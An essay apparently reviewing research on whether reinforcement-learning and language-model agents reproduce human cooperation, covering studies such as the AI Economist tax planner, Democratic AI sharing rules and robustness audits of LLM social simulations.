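The reward formula contains only the agent's own cleaning and the group average, so "conformity" would describe it as well as "reputation" does. Researchers could test which one motivates people by showing them the group average but not what any individual had done. If people mainly want to match the average, they should clean about as much as in the identifiable condition, but if they care about their reputation, they should clean less, because nobody can tell who did the work.

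People and agents can respond alike for different reasons, as Kasberger and colleagues showed by comparing people with Q-learners in 12 versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. Both earn 25 if they both defect, and 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version, if they both cooperate. The algorithms' discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, and in the laboratory the same number was the chance that the game would continue for another round. The team recruited 240 people for four of the versions and used data from earlier experiments for the other eight.

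| Chance of another round | Reward for mutual cooperation | Cooperation, people | Cooperation, Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 8% | 0% |
| 75% | 40 | 60% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 40 | 80% | 39% |
| 90% | 48 | 89% | 66% |
| 95% | 48 | 88% | 60% |

People and algorithms both generally cooperated more when the reward was higher and the game was more likely to continue. With the standard learning settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions, and the difference was significant in eight.

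People and algorithms also used different strategies. In the four versions most favourable to cooperation, between 83% and 95% of people's estimated strategies were tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, or grim trigger. The algorithms mostly used two rules that people did not use, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players who follow win-shift-lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

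So the algorithms correctly predict which way incentives push people, but not how people sustain cooperation. This difference would matter if an intervention made accidental defections more common, because pairs using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift return to cooperating after an accident, while pairs using grim trigger keep defecting.

Using a procedure closer to the one in laboratory experiments made the algorithms' strategies more like people's, but their cooperation rates less so. Laboratory participants change partners after each repeated game, while the algorithms had kept the same partner throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched algorithms within groups of ten, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, but cooperation fell below 10% in all but the two most favourable versions.

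### A taboo with no purpose

McKee and colleagues at least compared their agents' behaviour with people's. A better-known claim, from a team with some of the same members, has not been tested in this way. Every society has rules that seem to serve no material purpose, such as what to wear or which harmless foods to avoid. In the research paper behind the DeepMind article of the same title, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that these "silly rules" give people practice in enforcing rules that matter.

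The agents collect berries of 24 colours, each worth four points. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, and then reduces the value of every later berry to one point. By then an agent has eaten many other berries and can't easily tell which one poisoned it.

Agents also have a beam that takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some populations, eating a pink berry is taboo. Any agent that eats one is marked by a different colour that the others can see, and an agent that hits a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20. In other populations, a second, harmless berry is also taboo.

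Agents without any taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Those with a taboo did, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. They learned to punish before they learned to obey. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry produced more offenders early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. They could use that skill to enforce any taboo, but they had to learn separately which berries to avoid. With better enforcement, they learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster.

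Köster and colleagues checked this account by placing single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents from populations with the harmless taboo were quicker to hit a marked player and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Because the researchers decided which populations had the extra taboo, this is good evidence of its effect on these agents.

But the benefit was temporary. The team divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with one taboo against 15 with two. After correction for multiple comparisons, the extra taboo raised total rewards significantly only in the fourth and fifth periods. Köster and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), that the better outcomes came "in the middle stages of learning". The published paper includes this timing in its results section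 but not in its abstract.

From these results, Köster and colleagues suggest that silly rules in human societies may exist partly to train people to comply with important ones. They caution that higher group payoffs in a simulation don't justify concluding that silly rules evolved for this reason, and that 12 agents are too few to represent a society. They also acknowledge that the environment supplied both the taboos and a large reward for enforcing them. The simulation therefore doesn't explain why people punish someone for breaking a harmless taboo, which is a large part of what needs explaining.

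Silly rules have other possible explanations. They may signal who belongs to a group, or survive because people copy traditions without knowing which parts matter. In an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, silly rules helped agents judge whether their group enforced its rules at all. The order of learning is also disputed. In *Spurious normativity*, agents learn to enforce before they comply, but *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a work on how people acquire norms, argues that early enforcement builds on early compliance. On that view, people become used to normal behaviour and then react badly to unfamiliar behaviour, a reaction that takes little practice.

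To test the practice account, researchers could have groups of people play the berry game with no taboo, one taboo or two, without telling them which berry is poisonous. They would then move everyone to a new map where only a new poisonous berry is taboo. If practice in enforcement carries over, the groups that had two taboos should punish offenders sooner and avoid the new poison faster. A further group should spend the same time shooting at moving targets that have broken no rule. If that group did equally well, the benefit would come from better aim, not from enforcing norms. People may also master the beam within minutes, and then the extra taboo would only make them lose points.

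*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examines whether people who watch others punish some violations work out a general rule for punishing new ones. This could show whether enforcement carries over from one norm to another, but the participants learn by watching, whereas Köster and colleagues' account depends on practice.

### Why people and agents differ

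Agents get far more experience in an environment than people do. Each of McKee and colleagues' agents trained for 100 million steps, while people played about 28,000 steps after six short tutorials. At the pace of the human games, 100 million steps would take 69 days without a break. Kasberger and colleagues' algorithms played at least 100 million rounds, while their human participants usually played no more than 15 repeated games.

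People make up for this with what they already know. They understood that the bars stood for each person's contribution, and they had taken turns at other things all their lives. Matching training time to real time is difficult, but only one of the two DeepMind studies needs to do it. McKee and colleagues don't, because they compare how agents behave after training with how people behave. Köster and colleagues do, because the benefit they found appears only partway through training.

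Prior knowledge also makes agreement between people and agents harder to interpret. If people take turns because they learned to share chores as children, their behavior is not evidence that concern for reputation during the game led them to do so. Researchers could investigate the effect of prior knowledge by recruiting people from places with different customs for sharing work.

None of the agents discussed here can use language, which makes a large difference to people. Hertz and colleagues describe foraging experiments by Janssen and others in which participants shared a renewable resource, much like the apples in Harvest. When people could talk but not punish, they divided the space into regions of equal size, whereas the agents in Harvest, which could punish but not talk, held very unequal territories by force. Talking improved cooperation considerably even when people had no way to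 enforce promises. Researchers don't know whether it does so by helping people coordinate, building trust or putting pressure on free riders. A constructive tone seems to matter more than what people say.

Finally, agents in a simulation often resemble each other more than people do. McKee and colleagues varied the weight their agents gave to reputation (α), but only between 2.4 and 3.0, so no agent was indifferent to it, whereas human groups usually include someone who is. Leaving out this variation can change the result for the group even if the average is right. In other MARL experiments that Hertz and colleagues review, groups that mixed selfish and altruistic agents often did better than uniform groups with the same average altruism.

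### What a simple learner is good for

Defenders of MARL can reply that an agent built on few assumptions is useful even when it behaves unlike people. If an agent rewarded only for collecting apples reproduces some human behaviour, that behaviour may not require a special social motive. If it fails to, the difference suggests what the model is missing. Behavioural economists worked this way when they found that people depart from the selfish choices standard theory predicts, and added a dislike of inequality to the theory to explain why.

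This is a good use of a simple learner if the difference doesn't depend on the learning settings. In Kasberger and colleagues' game with a 95% chance of continuing and a reward of 40, people cooperated 27 percentage points more than the standard algorithms. When the researchers greatly increased the algorithms' exploration, the algorithms cooperated two points more than people, so the first gap alone isn't evidence of human goodwill. Settings can also make algorithms match people. *Mimicking Human Behavior in the Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) describes a Q-learner that switches to mostly defecting in about the same range of probabilities as people did in earlier experiments, but it does so with high learning rates and after randomised training.

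A motive that makes agents behave like people isn't necessarily the one people have. In Cleanup alone, researchers have improved cooperation by giving agents a dislike of inequality, a reward for influencing others, a tendency to return kindness, altruism or a concern for reputation. To choose between these motives, researchers need to test situations where they would lead to different behavior, such as when players see only the group average.

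Researchers also need to compare the agents with simpler models of people. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder assume that experience and payoffs affect only a person's first move in each repeated game, and that later moves depend on what happened in the previous round. Their model predicted cooperation rates in held-out data at least as well as models with more parameters and less interpretable machine-learning methods. A comparable test for Cleanup would fit the reputation reward to half of the 24 human groups and predict when members of the other half go to the river. Researchers could then compare these predictions with those from a single hand-written rule, such as going to clean whenever apples run short.

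## Can a policy found in simulation be trusted to work on people?

People and trained agents often respond to a change in the same direction but by different amounts. Anyone choosing a tax or a fishing quota needs to know the amounts too, because they determine which rule works best. Some researchers let a program search for the best rule inside a simulation, but the program may find a rule that succeeds only because the simulated people are unrealistic.

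### A planner that learns to tax

The best-known attempt is the AI Economist, which a team led by the software company Salesforce built to design income taxes. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, describe a small world in which four agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each agent's reward is the change in its utility:

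u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the number of coins it owns, L is its total effort so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value.

A fifth learner, the planner, sets the taxes. Each episode has ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the program collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents. The planner can observe what the agents own and trade, but not their skills. Its reward is the change in social welfare, which Zheng and colleagues mainly define as equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality ranges from 0 if one agent owns everything to 1 if all agents own the same amount. This measure leaves out effort, so an economy's score doesn't fall if everyone has to work twice as hard for the same coins. A second measure averages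 the agents' utilities, which include effort, and gives poorer agents more weight.

The workers and the planner learn at the same time, so each keeps changing the problem the other faces. Unskilled agents who face high taxes early in training could also learn that work is never worth the effort. The team therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes with a cap that rose gradually from 10% to 100%.

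The agents with the least building skill learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled agent bought materials and built. Agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high-income and low-income years, which moved more of their income into lower-rate brackets.

### The comparison with the Saez formula

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate at each level of income:

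τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

*G* is the weight that society gives to an extra coin for people above that income, and *a* describes how incomes are distributed around it. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 1.5, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the best rate from 31% to 12%.

In the 2020 experiments, equality times productivity was 16% higher under the planner than under the Saez formula. Equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower under the planner than in an economy without taxes.

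The gain was smaller in a revised version of *The AI Economist* by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), at 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. On the utility measure, it was 8% and 2%, respectively. One likely reason is that the formula used for comparison performed better. In 2020 the team estimated its elasticity from simulated incomes and tax rates. In 2021 they tried many values and used the one that produced the highest welfare, about 3, although a standard estimate would have been 0.87.

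The two values differ largely because the formula assumes that one worker's choices don't affect another's. In the simulation, a higher tax on the top builder's income made that agent buy fewer materials. Prices fell, and the gatherers earned less even though their own incomes never reached that tax bracket. Real economies have such links too, so this is a useful finding about the formula's limits. The team also tested the planner in a simpler economy of 100 workers who don't affect each other, where the formula should be right. The planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula, which is good verification of the method.

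The tax rates themselves transfer much less well. On maps divided by water, the best rates depended on which agents started on the side with wood. Zheng and colleagues regard this as evidence that the method adapts to its environment. It also means that a tax schedule learned in one simulated economy may be wrong even for another simulated economy.

### The trial with human participants

The 2020 paper also reports a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Americans played in groups of four for $5 plus a bonus of up to $10. Each group went through four five-minute episodes in random order, with no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez rates or rates learned by the planner. The game differed from the simulation in several ways:

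| | Simulation | Trial with people |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Open market for wood and stone | None, because no trading interface was usable enough |
| Actions that cost effort | Moving, gathering, trading and building | Building only |
| The planner's tax rates | Could change every tax year | One fixed schedule |
| Income limits of the brackets | Based on US brackets | A third as high, because people produced less |

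The lack of trade matters most, because Zheng and colleagues had attributed much of the planner's advantage to the market. Under the Saez rates, the top builder gathered more of its own materials and bought less from poorer agents. That shift couldn't happen in a game without a market. The trial also did not test the 16% gain, because the fixed schedule had been no more than competitive with the Saez rates in simulation.

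In the first batch, which had 58 participants and 51 usable episodes, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez and federal rates on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In the second batch, with 60 usable episodes, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on the measure that favours the poor. The paper's main text shows a different measure for each batch, so it doesn't show whether either result held in both.

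The team dropped 14 of the 125 episodes because the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins in total. They had a reason to filter, since some participants had connection problems. But taxes can also reduce production, so this filter would remove the episodes in which a tax schedule reduced it most.

Unlike the trained agents, people also blocked each other's access to materials and trapped each other in corners. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the missing market was partly responsible. They found the results encouraging but did not endorse the schedule for use in a real economy. The 2021 version relies on simulation alone. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of such work by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), reasonably calls the human results "somewhat equivocal".

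### Do adaptive agents answer the Lucas critique?

The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is an objection to predicting the effects of a new rule from behaviour under the old one. If people work 38 hours a week when the tax rate is 20%, a government that expects them to work 38 hours at 50% will probably be wrong, because they chose their hours with the old rate in mind. In response, many economists model what people want and what they can do, which may stay the same when the rules change, and predict behaviour from that.

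Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its workers adapt to the taxes. This is true of the workers' habits, since an agent that learned to work hard under low taxes can learn to work less under high ones, and can discover ways to avoid tax that no historical record contains. But the researchers wrote the reward that determines how the agents adapt.

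Take an agent that owns 100 coins and has the materials for a house worth 11.3 coins. In the 2021 version, building costs 2.1 units of effort and η is 0.23. Ignoring the part of its tax that the agent gets back, the coins from the house add this much to its utility:

| | Tax rate of 40% | Tax rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.23 | 2.33 | 1.95 |
| η = 0.15 | 3.38 | 2.82 |

With η at 0.23, raising the tax from 40% to 50% stops the agent from building, because the gain falls below the effort of 2.1. With η at 0.15, the agent builds at both rates. Both agents adapt perfectly well, but a planner would learn from only one of them that the tax increase stops building. To find out which agent is more realistic, researchers need evidence on how strongly real people respond to taxes, the same evidence they need to estimate the elasticity in Saez's formula.

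The researchers also decided what the agents can do. The agents can shift income between years, but they can't hide it, emigrate, strike or vote the planner out. A tax also can't change what they want, whereas a person who considers a tax unfair may work less out of resentment even when more work would pay. The original critique applies here too, because the preferences that the model treats as stable have changed with the tax.

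Changing the type of agent can change the answer too. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, added voting to the AI Economist and built a similar world with agents that run on language models. Among the reinforcement learners, building was most common relative to trading under a system in which agents voted and the government carried out the result. Among the language-model agents, the system that encouraged the most building depended on whether the program running the game had equality or productivity as its goal. The two worlds differ in many details, and Dizaji says the findings need further evaluation.

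### A simulation fitted to the pandemic

The Salesforce team next applied the method to a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, based on real data, in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021). The learners are the 50 states and Washington, D.C., which each choose how strict their restrictions are, and the federal government, which chooses payments of up to $55 per person per day. The team calibrated the simulation on 2020 data and tested it on data from the first four months of 2021, where it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths.

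In the simulation, the learned rules started stricter than the real ones and relaxed sooner. They led to fewer deaths, higher average unemployment and a 4.7% gain in the federal government's measure of welfare. The gain persisted under most of the tested changes to the strength of the simulated responses.

Citizens in this model don't learn. A given level of restrictions always has the same effect on infections and unemployment, however long it has lasted, so nobody tires of a lockdown or stops complying. Although the governments adapt, the Lucas critique applies in its original form to the citizens' behaviour, which matters most. Trott and colleagues acknowledge the fixed responses as a limitation, and note that their rules benefited from data that no government had in March 2020. They "do not endorse using the AI policies learned in this simulation" for actual policymaking. They are right,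 and better calibration alone wouldn't change that, because the data come from the restrictions that states actually imposed.

### Virtual players copied from people

Another approach is to model simulated people on real ones, then test the resulting rule on new participants. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this with a four-player investment game. In each of ten rounds, players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines each player's share. In unequal groups, one player receives 10 coins per round and the other three receive as few as 2 each.

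Suppose that the rich player contributes 5 coins and the others contribute both of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, which three familiar rules would divide as follows:

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

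Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player gives up 5 coins and gets 2.5 back, so a rule that favours the poorer majority can discourage the player who could contribute the most.

The team first used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train neural networks to imitate how people contribute and vote. A planner then learned a sharing rule that would win as many votes as possible from these virtual players. Next, 2,508 new participants played one game under the learned rule and one under a familiar rule, then voted on which to use in another paid game. The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarian, 60.8% against libertarian and 54.5% against liberal egalitarian sharing. In the most unequal groups, it had no clear advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule, with 47.4% of the votes. The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing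 to players who contribute less than about half of their coins.

Koster and colleagues then trained a second planner in the same way, except that its virtual players were self-interested learners instead of copies of people. In unequal groups, this planner learned to give most of the fund to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. But when 736 new participants tried both rules, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on human data. Under the second planner's rule, the rich player quickly stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all players started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well.

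This is the clearest demonstration that a rule can work for simulated learners but fail with people. It also shows where the learners were good enough, which nobody could have known without testing both rules on people. Rules developed with self-interested learners can still work for people, though. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another planner for the same kind of game, trained on simulated players that adapted quickly to each rule it tried. Its rule also worked with human groups.

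### Keeping a common pool alive

In a later study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) made the problem harder by letting the resource run out. In their game, a manager hands out resources from a pool of 200 units to four players. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40% on its way back to the pool. The pool can't exceed 200 units, and the game ends when it is empty.

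The simplest rules failed in different ways. When the manager divided the pool equally, players could live off what others returned, and only 5% of human groups kept the pool going for 40 rounds. When the manager gave each player a share proportional to what that player last returned, anyone who returned nothing once got nothing from then on. The pool lasted in 60% of these groups, but never with all four players still taking part.

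The researchers again trained a planner on virtual players copied from people, this time to maximise what players kept over the whole game. In the first experiment, with 640 new participants, the learned rule produced about 150% more than the proportional rule, with less inequality. The pool lasted in 65% of groups, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. When players returned nothing, the planner cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then tempted them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

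The team turned this pattern into a formula that people could understand. The manager divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to past returns, where R is the size of the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

The large exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The equal part is 0.2% of the pool at 150 units, 32% at 190 and 100% at 200. The virtual players' behaviour implied that this rule would do about as well as the learned one, and it did in a new experiment with new people. This is strong evidence that the virtual players were a good model of people, because the rule was absent from their training data.

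After retraining on 453 more human groups, a new planner led to somewhat higher production than the formula, but also to more inequality. Players still preferred the formula and considered it fairer and easier to understand. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Production rose from the first to the third under the new planner and fell under the proportional rule, so the planner's benefit did not depend on players being inexperienced.

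In simulation, games under the first learned rule lasted 271 rounds on average, but this forecast remains untested in people because no human group played a single game for much more than 40 rounds. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) instead examines whether a learned planner can sustain cooperation when each member of a network is also a local pool and exchanges resources only with neighbours.

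### Imitation has its own Lucas problem

Virtual players trained to imitate people are in one respect more exposed to the Lucas critique than the workers in the AI Economist, because they reproduce how people behaved under earlier rules while the planner searches for a new one. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because designing a good rule requires a good model of people, and training that model requires data on how people behave under that rule.

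Researchers can train a rule in simulation, try it on people, add the new data to the model and train again. In one project, this process started from a random rule and after about seven rounds produced a rule more popular than strong ones designed by people. Each trial replaces an assumption about people's reactions with an observation. The method is sound, but it only works where trials are cheap and a bad rule does little harm.

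Even repeated trials can miss some reactions. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitation can't predict a whole group's shift from one stable pattern to another, as when a new technology spreads suddenly once enough people have it. Participants may also act strategically if they know their behaviour will shape the final rule. The review concludes that the field is largely at the proof-of-concept stage and its rules aren't ready for real use.

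### From a small game to a tax system

The experiments by Koster and colleagues support an intervention claim about British and American online workers who played in groups of four for about half an hour, for a few pounds. Extending that claim to a tax system requires several more assumptions. Bareinboim and Pearl's transport formula could adjust for a different mix of people, but not for a different situation.

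The number of people matters most. When four players share a fund equally, someone who contributes one coin gets 0.4 coins back and can see whether the others are contributing. Among 4,000 players, the same coin would return 0.0004, and nobody could keep track of the others. A rule that works by coaxing individual players back into a group of four may not work in a country of millions.

In the experiment, the computer decided at random who would be rich, so the rich player had no reason to feel that they had earned the money. People may resist redistribution more strongly when they have worked for what they have. The players could also only choose how much to contribute, whereas a real taxpayer has years to find loopholes, hire an accountant or support a party that promises to repeal the tax.

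A hypothesis about the mechanism carries over best from simulation to people. One such hypothesis is that brief exclusion sustains a shared fund better than permanent exclusion. An institution that resembles the game is the natural place to test it. For example, a community loan fund lends from a limited pool and depends on repayments to make new loans. It could randomly assign local groups of borrowers to its existing rule or to one with brief exclusions, then track repayments, departures and attempts to cheat over several years.

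## Do agents built on language models represent human groups better?

People bring a lifetime of experience to a game like Cleanup, while MARL agents start with random behaviour. Many researchers have therefore switched to agents built on large language models, which have already been trained on vast amounts of human writing.

In these simulations, a program sends the model a text with a persona (a short description of the character it should play), the rules and the events so far. The model replies in words, and the program turns the reply into an action, such as contributing 10 points. Rewards usually don't adjust the model during the simulation, so its behaviour changes only because the text about past events changes.

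One advantage of agents built on language models is that they can talk, which none of the MARL agents discussed so far could do. They can take turns without 100 million steps of practice, and the modeller does not have to express everything people value as a reward. They also address an old complaint that simulated people follow crude rules and have no beliefs or memories.

Agents built on language models still depend on the modeller's assumptions, which now enter through the prompt and the training text. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the field, notes that the training text heavily overrepresents Western and English-speaking cultures.

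### Believable agents

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Subjective checks were the main form of validation in 22 of the studies and the only form in 15. In these checks, researchers, paid online workers or sometimes a language model judged whether the agents were believable, or the researchers pointed to a loose resemblance to a well-known social pattern. About half of the studies compared their agents with outside evidence in some objective way, an improvement on older agent-based models. But most of the 35 drew their conclusions from a single run.

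Believability is weak evidence that these agents represent human groups, because language models are good at sounding human. Taillandier and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges talked to both a person and a program, and took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. A model can pass that test and still make different choices from people about money or fishing.

Even objective checks often measured the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a ranking algorithm affects a social network, comparing the agents' writing style with real posts provides little evidence about that effect. Larooij and Törnberg recommend checking behaviour that the algorithm could affect, such as what users share and whom they follow.

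### Same persona, different layout

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a result depends on details that should not matter. Two copies of a model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 seeds per condition. The persona always described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but the researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

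With the model gpt-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a list than when it was a paragraph. The effect of the layout varied greatly between models:

| Model | Change in cooperation from persona layout |
|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4-5 | About 77 points |
| gpt-5.2 | 76 points |
| gemini-2.5-flash | About 36 points |
| deepseek-v3.2 | About 1 point |

In another test, gpt-5.2 played against a program that always cooperates. A player earns 3 points per round by cooperating with this opponent and 5 by defecting. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so the first group must have almost always defected and the second almost always cooperated.

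Running more seeds would not have exposed this problem, because every run in a condition uses the same persona text. There is also no reason to think a paragraph describes a person more faithfully than a table does. The layout is effectively a free parameter, and a researcher who tries several layouts can pick the one that matches the human data.

Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, but changing how the prompt presented past rounds usually moved it by less than 10 points. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar pattern in twelve smaller models. Changing what the agents were told made a significant difference in 56 of 111 comparisons, but presenting the same information differently did so in only 8 of 71. In one of those eight, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut a model's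 cooperation by 58 points.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate AI. The agents posted, replied and reposted for 15 rounds. When slightly more of the starting network's connections were between like-minded agents, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%. How often agents were active and how much they remembered made no significant difference.

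Real networks also differ in how they start, so sensitivity to the starting network is not a defect, but it limits the claim to networks where like-minded people are already connected. The fixed opinions limit it further, because the simulation can show who talks to whom but not whether people's views become more extreme. Sensitivity to a bulleted list is a defect, because it has no counterpart in society.

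### Stronger claims need stronger audits

Ye and colleagues propose that a claim should be no stronger than its robustness tests support. For an exploratory claim, researchers should at least show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, seed or model. To claim a mechanism, they should also vary the agents' descriptions and memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and how they measure the outcome. Claims about public policy need the most thorough audit, especially in open-ended simulations and in fields such as public health.

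Their checklist, TRAILS, separates changes to the design of a simulation, such as its network or population, from changes only in how the same information is presented. Because nobody can test everything on the checklist, the researchers suggest starting with the choices most likely to affect the claimed mechanism, trying several alternatives for each, and using models from several developers before making claims about language-model agents in general.

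Cost is a serious obstacle. At mid-2025 prices, Larooij and Törnberg put one run with 100 agents and the model GPT-4.1 at $100. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would therefore cost $100,000. (They give half a million, but this does not follow from their own figures.)

A simulation can pass an audit without resembling people. Models trained on much the same text may share a mistake, the objection Orzack and Sober raised against robustness analysis. Ye and colleagues accept that even a result that passes every test is weaker than evidence from human participants.

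### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Suppose a group of ten people cooperates in 40% of its decisions. Four members might always cooperate while six never do, or each member might cooperate 40% of the time. A rule that expels anyone who cooperates less than a quarter of the time would remove six people in the first case and nobody in the second. A policymaker can't predict which will happen from a simulation that matches only the group's average.

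Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared both levels. They used data from a large experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Cooperation fell at first, then levelled off at about the same level in a regular grid and in an irregular network where some people had many more neighbours. The researchers put language-model agents into the same networks and called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

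They tried nine models on the grid and chose the one whose average came closest to people's, a version of Llama 4. Its good fit on the grid is therefore partly a result of selection. Still, it also reproduced the early decline and the similarity between the two networks. The individual agents were less convincing:

| Condition | People: average cooperation (standard deviation) | Agents: average cooperation (standard deviation) |
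|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Irregular network, neighbours reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ in how often they cooperate. In three of the four conditions, the agents differed from each other less than half as much as people did. The gap was smaller in the irregular network with fixed neighbours, but even there, a model in which everyone cooperates at random at the same rate came closer to the human distribution. That model contains no reasoning, though it had the advantage of using the true human average.

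The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues estimated how likely a player was to cooperate given its own last move and the share of neighbours who had cooperated. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the agents' probability of cooperating again after a cooperative move typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. After a defection, the agents' probability of cooperating moved in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbours cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players improved the fit in some respects but did not correct these reactions.

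A simulation like this may be good enough to forecast average cooperation in a similar experiment. But it is a poor basis for predicting what happens if, say, people can choose their neighbours, because that depends on how individuals react to each other.

### Good at the first move

Bin Tareaf compared the twelve models with published human results in several classic games. In one, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how much to put into a common fund. Every point contributed returns 0.4 points to each player. People typically contribute about half of their points in the first round and much less by the tenth.

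Eight of the eleven models with enough data came within 10 percentage points of the human average in the first round. None did in the last round. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change, and only one declined:

| Players | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Hand-written conditional cooperators | 48% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 55% | 97% |
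| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 50% | 99% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 15% | 0% |

Older kinds of agents sometimes matched human behavior better than language models did. The hand-written conditional cooperators followed the decline in human contributions well. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple reinforcement learner cooperated in 42% of rounds, within the 20–50% range typical of human studies, while none of the twelve language models did. But the same learner's contributions in the other game hardly declined, so it isn't a good general model of people either.

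The models did worst at reproducing the effect of an intervention. In the human experiment that served as the benchmark, people contributed more when they could pay to punish each other. Of the nine models Bin Tareaf could compare on this, four contributed significantly less when punishment was allowed, by as much as 53 percentage points. Anyone using these agents to decide whether to introduce fines could have got the direction of the effect wrong.

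These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and larger ones may do better. The largest of them was the only one whose contributions declined, and the Llama 4 agents in the network experiment reproduced the human decline in cooperation. Researchers need to repeat such benchmarks with each new generation of models.

### Agents with nothing at stake

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that changing the model would not fully solve the problem. They start from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using a lot of computing power eventually beat methods based on human expertise. In Sutton's examples, such as chess, both methods attempt the same task. Language models, however, are trained to predict text, which is a different task from acting in a society. For example, a model can predict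 what a fisher would write about a lake with no fish, but it loses nothing if the fish are gone.

On this view, cooperation is a problem only for agents whose interests can conflict. Downes and colleagues expect language models to be adequate for studying how conventions and information spread, but not for studying bargaining, punishment or free riding. A MARL agent, by contrast, has something like a stake in the outcome, because its rewards change its later behaviour.

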